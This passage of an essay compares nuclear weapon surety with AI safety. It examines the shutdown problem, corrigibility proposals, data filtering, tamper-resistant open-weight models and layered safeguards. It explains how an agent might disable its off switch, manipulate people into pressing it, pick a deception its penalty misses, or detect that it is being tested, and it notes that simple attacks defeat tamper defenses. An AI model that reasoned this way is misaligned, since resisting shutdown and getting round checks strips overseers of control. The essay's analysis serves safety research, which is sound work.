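Suppose a software developer borrowed the idea and confined an AI agent with a safeguard that opened only to one sequence of 24 binary digits and locked permanently after a wrong entry. Random noise would have about a one in 17 million chance of opening it. But if the agent could copy the checking program and try a million sequences a second on the copy, it would find the right one in less than 17 seconds and could then enter it in the real safeguard at the first attempt. The developer therefore couldn't use the figure for random noise to estimate the agent's chance of opening the safeguard.

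The agent could not find a 128-digit sequence by trying every possibility, but it might read the sequence in a file, alter the program that checks it, or persuade an employee to enter it. A longer sequence would not prevent any of these, so the developer would have to examine each route separately.

A search program can also find routes that nobody has thought of, even if it understands nothing. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment that used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the best ones, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of its solutions used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. An engineer would have thought it very unlikely that parts connected at random would form a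 useful radio, but the algorithm found one because it kept whatever scored well. Soares and Fallenstein add that it would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant.

### Why an agent might prevent its own shutdown

An agent can have a reason to stay switched on even if it has no fear of death and no goal concerning its own survival. *Shutdown problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI safety, points out that even the goal of bringing someone coffee implies avoiding shutdown. In the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

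Suppose an agent values delivering coffee at 1 and expects a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9. If it disables the switch, which takes time and effort worth 0.01, its expected value is 0.99. The agent therefore does better by disabling the switch, even though its goal is only to deliver coffee. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because the same intermediate steps help achieve many different goals.

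Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to generalize the claim in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a simple virtual environment in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. The agent has further options only if it enters a room. If every state is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, its best choice will usually be to enter one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

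The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), thinks these arguments need more support than they have received. He points out that an agent may have several goals at once. Staying switched on might help it deliver coffee but conflict with another goal, such as respecting people's wishes. He also notes that anyone worried about an existential catastrophe has to show that agents would resist shutdown when staying on would cause one. A catastrophe would severely set back many goals, so an agent with those goals would have a reason to stop.

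Thorstad criticizes a related argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They roughly assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the best behaviour in training, so most of the goals it could learn might favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad replies that a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake either, even though the situation is new. He argues that modern AI systems generalize from their training in a similar way, so the goals that fit the training are not equally likely.

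This is a strong objection to counting possible goals and treating the result as a probability. Sandia's engineers had the same problem with stray signals of unknown origin, but they could choose a pattern that limited the chance of an accidental match. Nobody has a comparable limit for the goals an AI system may acquire in training, so designers cannot rule out the agent that disables its off switch to deliver the coffee.

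### Error tolerance as a research aim

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI released their research agenda on 23 December 2014 under an earlier title. The agenda sets out three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct it. Soares and Fallenstein considered the third necessary because they thought mistakes in early systems were inevitable.

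Soares and Fallenstein called this third aim *error tolerance*. Programmers can correct an ordinary AI system by shutting it down and changing its code. A much more capable system might acquire other hardware, rewrite its own software or create further agents, and its programmers could lose control of it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent that would accept correction even if it could avoid it. They also thought it unsafe to delegate this research to a highly intelligent AI that might have reasons to deceive its programmers, because its answers on this subject would be unreliable.

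The best-known paper to come out of this work is Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. It defines an AI system as *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. The system must meet at least four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
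- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

Under the third and fourth requirements, an AI agent must do more than a weapon does. A weapon only has to stay still while technicians inspect and replace its strong links.

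Soares and colleagues simplified the problem to a single shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses it, and any agents it builds should obey the button too. The agent should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause them to press it. Unless somebody presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal goal. This last condition corresponds to "always" in nuclear surety. Without it, an agent that never does anything would meet the requirements.

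### Paying the agent not to care

The simplest approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down when somebody presses a shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 if it carries on. A shutdown reward of 2 gives it a reason to avoid being shut down, while a shutdown reward of 50 gives it a reason to get people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and then has much more to lose by shutting down.

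The philosopher Stuart Armstrong had suggested a way round this in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. A very intelligent AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

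In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that tells it whether somebody has pressed the button, and then takes a final action a₂. Its normal goal is a utility function U_N, which gives each outcome a number, and a second function U_S rewards shutting down. The agent maximizes a combination of the two:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

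U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

The term f is a compensation payment:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

E is the expected value. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the compensation is 8, and the agent expects 10 either way. If the agent wins the lottery and carrying on becomes worth 1,000, the compensation rises to 998.

The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, because the compensation does not depend on its final action, so U_S determines that action. It also has no reason to accept even a small loss in its normal goal just to make a press more or less likely. Before the button is pressed, it behaves exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and believes nobody will ever press the button.

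That last property is also the main weakness. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy construction machinery. It can make the machinery obey the button, but this takes slightly more effort. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
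|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown goal, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

Machinery that keeps running after a shutdown is a disaster under U_S, but the compensation cancels the entire penalty. The agent therefore saves the effort of making the machinery stop when the button is pressed. It would do the same if the saving were a thousandth of a point and the penalty a million. If the button broke, the agent would have no reason to repair it.

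The formula also encourages what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, for an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value given no press is then 10, and the compensation raises the value after a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. A more capable agent without access to the button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

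Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second problem. They considered the first harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. According to them, Armstrong's own version avoids the first problem but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so accept bad gambles. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximizing expected utility, not from anything peculiar to shutdown.

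Even with a working shutdown button, designers must decide what the agent should do when someone presses it. Unlike a disabled weapon, a crane that stops with its load in the air may not be safe. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent should stop its machinery at once, possibly endangering people nearby, or spend days dismantling what it has built. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt later accounted for this difficulty in their definition of *shutdown instructability*. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarizes the definition as three requirements: the agent must always shut down on request, it must ensure that people request shutdown whenever continuing would do more harm than good in expectation, and shutting down must never be harmful. The last requirement is partly a condition on the agent's surroundings, because it depends on what work people have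 let the agent take over.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the idea that an agent should learn something when a person tries to switch it off, which the indifferent agent does not. The person may know that the robot is about to do something bad, so a robot that is trying to help that person should treat the attempt as evidence against its planned action.

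In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

Suppose it believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the human makes the right decision 90 percent of the time, whether the action is good or bad:

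| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) | 4 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−20) | 6.8 |

Deferring is best because the human will usually stop the robot when the action is bad. The human sometimes blocks a good action, but the value lost is less than the harm from the disasters that deferring prevents. If the human never made mistakes, deferring would be worth 8.

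If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and deferring gives an average of only 9, because the human will wrongly switch it off one time in ten. The robot's aim is the same as before, but it now has a reason to disable the switch. With this human and these values, the robot does better by acting once it is more than about 95 percent sure that the action is good. If it is 80 percent sure, it defers only to a human who is right more than two times in three.

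The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot really is trying to maximize what the human values.
- Its uncertainty is accurate, and it treats the human's decision as evidence.
- The human's decisions depend on whether the action is good.
- Asking costs nothing, and a delay does no harm.
- The robot makes one decision and has no other way to learn what the human wants.

The 90 percent in this example is also a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect human who makes mistakes more often when little is at stake.

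The third assumption distinguishes a shutdown by a person from an accidental one. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of whether its action was good, leaving the switch connected would be worth only 2 in this example, compared with 4 for acting, so the robot would have a good reason to protect itself from lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example in which a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch the car off. An agent that judged its operators to be no better informed than the toddler would likewise conclude that it shouldn't let them switch it off.

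They also identify a problem with the fifth assumption. If the robot can get information elsewhere, it may disable the switch first, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Keeping the robot very uncertain might prevent this but would make it less useful, and they calculate that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper objection the year before. An agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction, but left uncertain about what satisfies them, might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. If its programmers then tried to shut it down, it would resist, because it is uncertain about which drug to use but not about whether they chose the right goal. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot has the right ultimate aim. That assumption is reasonable in a study of incentives, but a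 designer who needs an off switch in case the aim is wrong cannot rely on it.

In the original game, the human knows what the action is worth and the robot has only beliefs about it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by treating it as a game of incomplete information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) relaxes this assumption by letting both sides have private information. Giving either side more information can then make the robot defer more or less. An agent may therefore become less willing to accept shutdown after an improvement that seemed to help its operators, such as giving them better information.

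### Thornley's theorems

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for an agent that would accept shutdown, whereas Thornley asked which agents would not accept it. The results of Soares and colleagues concern agents that maximize expected utility, and Thornley wanted his to apply more widely.

His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Suppose it expects a 50 percent chance of a press if it leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent one, and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. If it values continued operation at 10 and shutdown at 0, the three options have expected values of 5, 9 and 1, so it tries to prevent the press.

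Thornley proves three theorems about such situations. First, an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Second, an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Third, patient agents will accept losses now to control the button later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses.

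In the example, preventing a press gains the agent 4. Suppose it must give up 1 today to get that gain later. An agent that values the future at 90 percent of the present values the gain at 3.6 and makes the trade, while one that values the future at 10 percent values the gain at 0.4 and does not. Operators generally want patient agents because long projects require patience, but patient agents also have the most reason to interfere.

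The theorems hold only for agents that meet certain conditions, most of which look harmless. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. It must also care only about the consequences of tampering, not about tampering itself. Thornley uses the theorems to guide designers. To be sure that an agent will not interfere with its shutdown button, they have to make it violate at least one condition, preferably while keeping it useful.

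Thorstad argues that the theorems show less about catastrophes than they may appear to. When his dog picks up something disgusting, it would rather eat it, but once he asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. He points out that Thornley's agent has not received a request. A request would also give the agent information. Suppose the agent expects +10 from carrying on, but an urgent warning from its operators convinces it that there is a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000 if it carries on. Carrying on is now worth about −40, so the agent prefers to shut down.

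Thornley argued that it may be hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of this and still stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which does not always obey him but will not eat him.

He is right that the theorems do not show that a catastrophe is likely. But his reply depends on an agent that believes the warning and cares about the harm. So does the off-switch game, which he cites in support, though he notes that the philosopher Sven Neth has criticized it. Designers of a safeguard need to know what happens if the agent lacks those qualities. The Walske limit for nuclear accidents similarly assumes that the crash has already happened.

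### Agents without a preference about when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens from start to finish, and its length depends on when the agent is shut down. The agent might prefer collecting five coins in an hour to collecting three in the same time, but it would have no preference between collecting five coins in one hour and fifty in two hours.

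An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra dollar, but someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician may still be torn after the same offer. This second kind of gap in preferences can survive small changes to the options. Any small change upsets indifference, so Soares and colleagues needed a compensation payment that constantly adjusted itself.

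Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent ignores how its actions affect the chances of an early or late shutdown, and does as well as it can for each length of time it might run. It then has no reason to give anything up to avoid being shut down.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents learn to vary the length at random. In one kind of test, an agent moves around a grid, collects coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. Cullen and colleagues score it on neutrality, which is highest when all available lengths are equally likely, and on usefulness, the share of available coins it collects for whichever length occurs. According to Thorstad, the trained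 agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on this measure of usefulness while collecting far less than it could. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. A perfectly neutral agent takes the short run half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets 100. Both have perfect usefulness scores because each collects every coin available in the run it takes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness.

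Thorstad calls this a high safety tax. The tax is real, and it comes from the feature that makes the proposal work, because an agent that extended its run whenever this was worthwhile would have the same reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Designers could perhaps reduce the tax with a narrower restriction that lets an agent extend a particular task but leaves it without preferences about human shutdown commands, provided it could reliably tell the two apart.

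The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose the opposite preference in *Shutdown seeking AI*. They suggest giving an AI the ultimate goal of being shut down and making it do useful work to reach that goal. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off. This resembles a weak link, because the dangerous condition itself disables the system. However, the AI might frighten or manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, an objection that Soares and colleagues raised against large rewards for shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it looks. An AI has no need to threaten anybody if it can switch itself off, though it still might if it can't reach the switch.

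*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it does not fully know. In the shutdown version, the human's message to the AI also carries an instruction about shutting down, and the AI can block or cause its own shutdown. The paper argues for uncertainty like that in the off-switch game and incomplete preferences like those Thornley uses. It also argues for non-Archimedean utilities, which let one consideration outrank another absolutely, so that no number of coins could outweigh obedience to a shutdown command.

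### Yudkowsky's case against restraining a hostile agent

Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking its shutdown button is generally unsatisfactory, though many programmers would try this simpler approach first. An agent that still has a reason to deceive its programmers will look for a way to do so that the penalty doesn't cover.

Suppose an agent could mislead its programmers in 10,000 ways and the penalty covers all but one. An agent that picked a way at random would almost certainly be penalized, but one that can search through them will pick the one the penalty doesn't cover. As with the unique signal, the share of bad inputs a safeguard blocks is a poor measure of its strength against something that chooses its inputs.

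Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". Programmers who run a search that would harm them if it succeeded have already made a mistake, even if they expect it to fail. Yudkowsky calls this idea the *non-adversarial principle*. Under this principle, designers should build an agent that never looks for a way past its safeguards, so that safety does not depend on their ability to outwit it.

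The principle also covers safeguards that the agent might later remove. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets the goal of an AI that wants to preserve its switch even if it can modify itself. An agent that merely tolerated the switch might remove it when it next rewrote its own code, much as the indifferent agent leaves the button out of its construction machinery.

Nobody has shown how to build such an agent. Soares and colleagues reported in 2015 that none of the proposals they examined met all their conditions, and later proposals either assume the agent has good aims or give up some performance. Programmers also have no reliable way to confirm that a finished agent lacks the unwanted motive. Until they have one, it makes sense to keep external barriers as well. These can stop an agent that is less capable than its designers feared, and they do little harm if the agent never tests them.

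Designers cannot calculate the combined protection by multiplying two small probabilities. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that training has given an agent a reason to escape, and that a barrier fails one in 1,000 random tests. Multiplying them gives a risk of one in a million. But if an agent with that reason would find a way through the barrier half the time, the true risk is one in 2,000. The random tests measured how the barrier performs when nothing is trying to get through it.

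## Which nuclear safety principles carry over to AI systems

Safeguards that remove something the system needs are the most promising ones to carry over to AI, because an agent searching for a way past its safeguards cannot get far without it. Early nuclear bombs had this protection while their capsule of nuclear material was kept apart from the bomb. The unique signal is the least promising safeguard to carry over, because it is designed for accidents, which don't search for a way to produce the signal.

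AI researchers rarely mention nuclear weapon surety. Those who filter training data or build tamper-resistant models do not compare their work to the capsule or the weak link, so those comparisons come from outsiders. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) is an exception, since it cites both the Goldsboro accident and Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS) as precedents for AI.

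### Models without the dangerous knowledge

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the model's knowledge is scattered among them. Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge afterwards, by training the model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge is still in the model, much as the nuclear material is inside a sealed-pit weapon. This matters most for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights, because anyone can download such a model and train it further, and the developers cannot recall the copies.

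In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of their models from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Before training, a program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". About 92 percent of the documents had too few of these terms to raise concern, and the strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version passed some of them to a second program, trained on labeled examples to tell threatening material from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

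The researchers measured success indirectly, using a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology, and did not test whether the models could help anyone make a weapon. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model judges each answer separately. In that format the filtered models did about as well as chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

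O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards that developers add to a finished model had generally failed within several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much, since anyone who can run a hundred can easily run more. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

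A crew could insert a capsule in flight, and a user can likewise supply a filtered model with what it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with each question. Unlike a bomb, which could not fetch its own capsule, an AI agent with a search engine could find the missing text itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could find the information without the model, so the model would add little. This argument is more reassuring for facts that are easy to look up than for work that combines many of them.

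Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. Other researchers trained models on text without toxic or other harmful content, and some of those models were easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer could not filter out the tendency to resist shutdown, because an agent can reason its way to it from almost any goal.

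### Smaller filters and deletable parts

Filtering by whole documents is crude because it can discard an entire article over one unwanted paragraph, or keep that paragraph to preserve the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that contained French phrases. They therefore filtered individual tokens.

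The researchers could only afford to train models too small to have dangerous abilities, so they filtered medical knowledge out of the training data as a stand-in. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models that cause concern are much larger. The filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions and did not do noticeably worse in other subjects.

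*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes the most literal counterpart of the capsule. The developers reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Training examples that clearly concern that subject change only the reserved part. For examples that clearly concern something else, the developers switch off the reserved part so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

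Unlike a filter, this method tolerates some labeling mistakes. Examples without a clear label can change the whole model, but Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled examples of the unwanted subject still mainly changed the reserved part. They used the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 percent. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to an ordinary level took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a common method of making a finished model forget. Restoring it after strict data filtering also took 92 million tokens, but the filter had discarded the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well.

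Missing knowledge is harder to confirm than a missing capsule. A technician could look into a bomb and see that the capsule was not there, but developers can only ask a model questions and try to retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better attempt might recover more knowledge than theirs did. Unlike a bomb, which cannot make its own plutonium, a model may also be able to infer a missing fact from related facts it kept.

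The armed services abandoned the removable capsule because they wanted weapons that were ready at once. Users may be just as unwilling to accept AI models that lack knowledge of biology or chemistry.

### Models that resist tampering

A developer who leaves dangerous knowledge in a model can try to make the model useless to anyone who tampers with it, which is roughly how a weak link works. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed training models so that they still do their intended job but are hard to adapt to a harmful one. The aim was to make harmful adaptation take more computing power, data and skill, as a supplement to restrictions on access.

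TAR, a method from 2024, repeatedly simulates attempts to retrain a model for harm and adjusts the model so that it would still refuse afterwards. A later method, SEAM, links harmful and harmless abilities so that training the model for harm also ruins its general performance. SEAM is the closer match for a weak link because the training that threatens the model's refusals is also supposed to destroy its usefulness, much as a fire destroys a weapon's capacitor, and nothing has to detect the tampering.

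In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple, well-known techniques could get harmful answers from models protected by either TAR or SEAM, without retraining them. SEAM did considerably worse than TAR in most of their tests.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of one model with different defenses, including TAR. For each model and each kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a general-knowledge test. This condition is fair to self-destructing models, because one that lost its abilities along with its refusals would count as safe, just as a weapon with a melted capacitor does. On a scale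 from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests, every model's most harmful result was above 0.74.

Weapon design suggests two reasons for these failures. First, a thermal weak link protects only against heat. SEAM similarly responds only to retraining, and Kuo and colleagues did not retrain the models. Second, a weak link has to be a part the weapon cannot work without, such as a capacitor. Most safeguards in language models suppress dangerous knowledge without removing it, so they are more like a cover over the capacitor.

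Some safeguards also fail in ordinary use, which a weapon engineer would call a normal environment. Companies routinely train open-weight models further on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by training their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The training did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly disabled *circuit breaking*, a method of training a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. This failure without an attack resembles a weapon's safety switch wearing out in storage.

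Tamper resistance can also reduce reliability. Kuo and colleagues found that the safeguarded models were generally worse at following ordinary, harmless instructions. The armed services objected to some weapon safety devices because they could make weapons less reliable, but those devices at least gave real protection.

### Keys and sensors

A permissive action link (PAL) keeps the code needed to use a weapon away from the weapon. Similarly, some proposals would make each specialized chip that runs AI models stop or slow down unless someone elsewhere regularly renews its license.

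Such a lock would resemble the launch lock on a Minuteman missile more than a PAL. A thief could remove the warhead and leave the launch lock behind, and someone could likewise copy a dangerous model to a chip without a lock. Licensing is therefore more useful against people who need thousands of advanced chips than against someone who already has a finished model and needs only a few. A license also does not reveal what a chip is computing, so it would not stop an AI agent from misbehaving on licensed chips, just as a code lock does not stop a crew that already has the code.

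The lock would also raise the "always" problem of making sure a system works when it is supposed to. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips at once, and each renewal has a one in 10,000 chance of failing by mistake. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 10,000 renewals succeed is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. At least one chip would stop in nearly two out of three renewal rounds. Unless the training run could continue without a few chips, its owners would soon want a way around the lock, like a weapon code set to eight zeros.

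A developer that keeps a model on its own computers already has a simpler kind of outside control, since users can only send requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining this with filtering, so that the model lacks the sensitive knowledge and the developer connects it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. This resembles the arrangement of the early 1950s, when a civilian custodian kept the capsule and released it for authorized use. The combined approach does not work for open-weight models, because the developer no longer controls what users connect to them.

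Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that AI safety should rest on limiting what a system can reach and not on training it to behave, since no country protects its warheads by educating the guards well. The general point is sensible, but the Navy long relied on submarine crews instead of coded locks. Governments have used physical barriers where they could and depended on people for the rest. Operators of an AI agent that needs wide access to do its job are in a similar position.

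Designers choose what a weapon's environmental sensing device detects, and the weapon can act on that information only as designed. The counterpart in AI is more troubling, because a model may be able to detect whether somebody is testing it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run.

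Good test results are weaker evidence of safety when a model detects that it is being tested, even though it might have behaved just as well otherwise. A capacitor's response to heat does not depend on whether it is being tested, so engineers can use results from a laboratory furnace to predict how it will behave in a burning aircraft. Three thousand tests of a model without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand only if the model would behave the same way when it saw no sign of a test, and more tests of the same kind would not establish that.

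### Layers that fail together

Since no single AI safeguard is reliable, many researchers recommend using several, an approach known as *defense in depth*. Ee and colleagues cite the Goldsboro accident, in which three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms failed, and conclude that it is dangerous to rely on one layer of defense "or even just a handful". They list ENDS with aviation and chemical plant safety as examples of layered approaches from other fields.

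Goldsboro supports this conclusion only in part, because the three failures had a common cause, and Sandia responded by relying on a few predictable parts rather than adding more layers. Ee and colleagues recommend independent measures, but their main model is cybersecurity, and they want AI developers to have something like the US government's catalog of 1,000 cybersecurity controls. Cybersecurity may still be the better guide for AI, since it deals with opponents who choose their actions, and software has no physical property, such as a melting point, that designers can rely on. A long list of controls then makes sense, as long as nobody estimates the combined risk by multiplying their failure rates, which would assume that the controls fail independently.

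Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much depends on independence. They imagine ten safety techniques, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still one in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Real cases lie somewhere between these extremes, but even a modest overlap matters a great deal. If there is a one in 100 chance of a situation that defeats all ten techniques, the total risk is at least one in 100, or 100 million times the independent figure.

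To see how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- Safety costs so much that developers skip it.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models start deceiving their developers early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
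- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Training in good behavior carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Basic idea | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favors the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
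| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | 2 |

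The techniques in the top three rows are the easiest to add to current training methods. Because they share five of the seven conditions, a developer who used all three would have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Dangerous carry-over from training threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which would probably be too expensive or too weak for companies to choose voluntarily.

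Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous carry-over. Dung and Mai consider the combination promising but do not know whether it would work in practice. Cost differs from the other conditions because adding a cheap technique does not make an expensive one cheaper, whereas one technique may catch a deception that another misses.

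Dung and Mai emphasize that these results are rough. They reasoned about the techniques but did not test them. They counted any condition that brings a non-negligible chance of failure, so the numbers in the table don't measure how likely a failure is. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. Brewer asked weapon engineers for specific reasons to expect independence, and Dung and Mai's analysis is a first attempt to collect such reasons for AI.

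O'Brien and colleagues provide some smaller-scale experimental evidence. Filtering does not stop a model from using information the user supplies, but circuit breaking largely does. Circuit breaking fails under retraining, which filtering resists much better. Each covers the other's main gap, much as the intent and trajectory strong links do in a weapon. However, none of the models they tested withstood a user who both retrained the model and supplied the information. An accident would produce both conditions only by chance, but a person can create them deliberately.

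### Safety cases and who judges them

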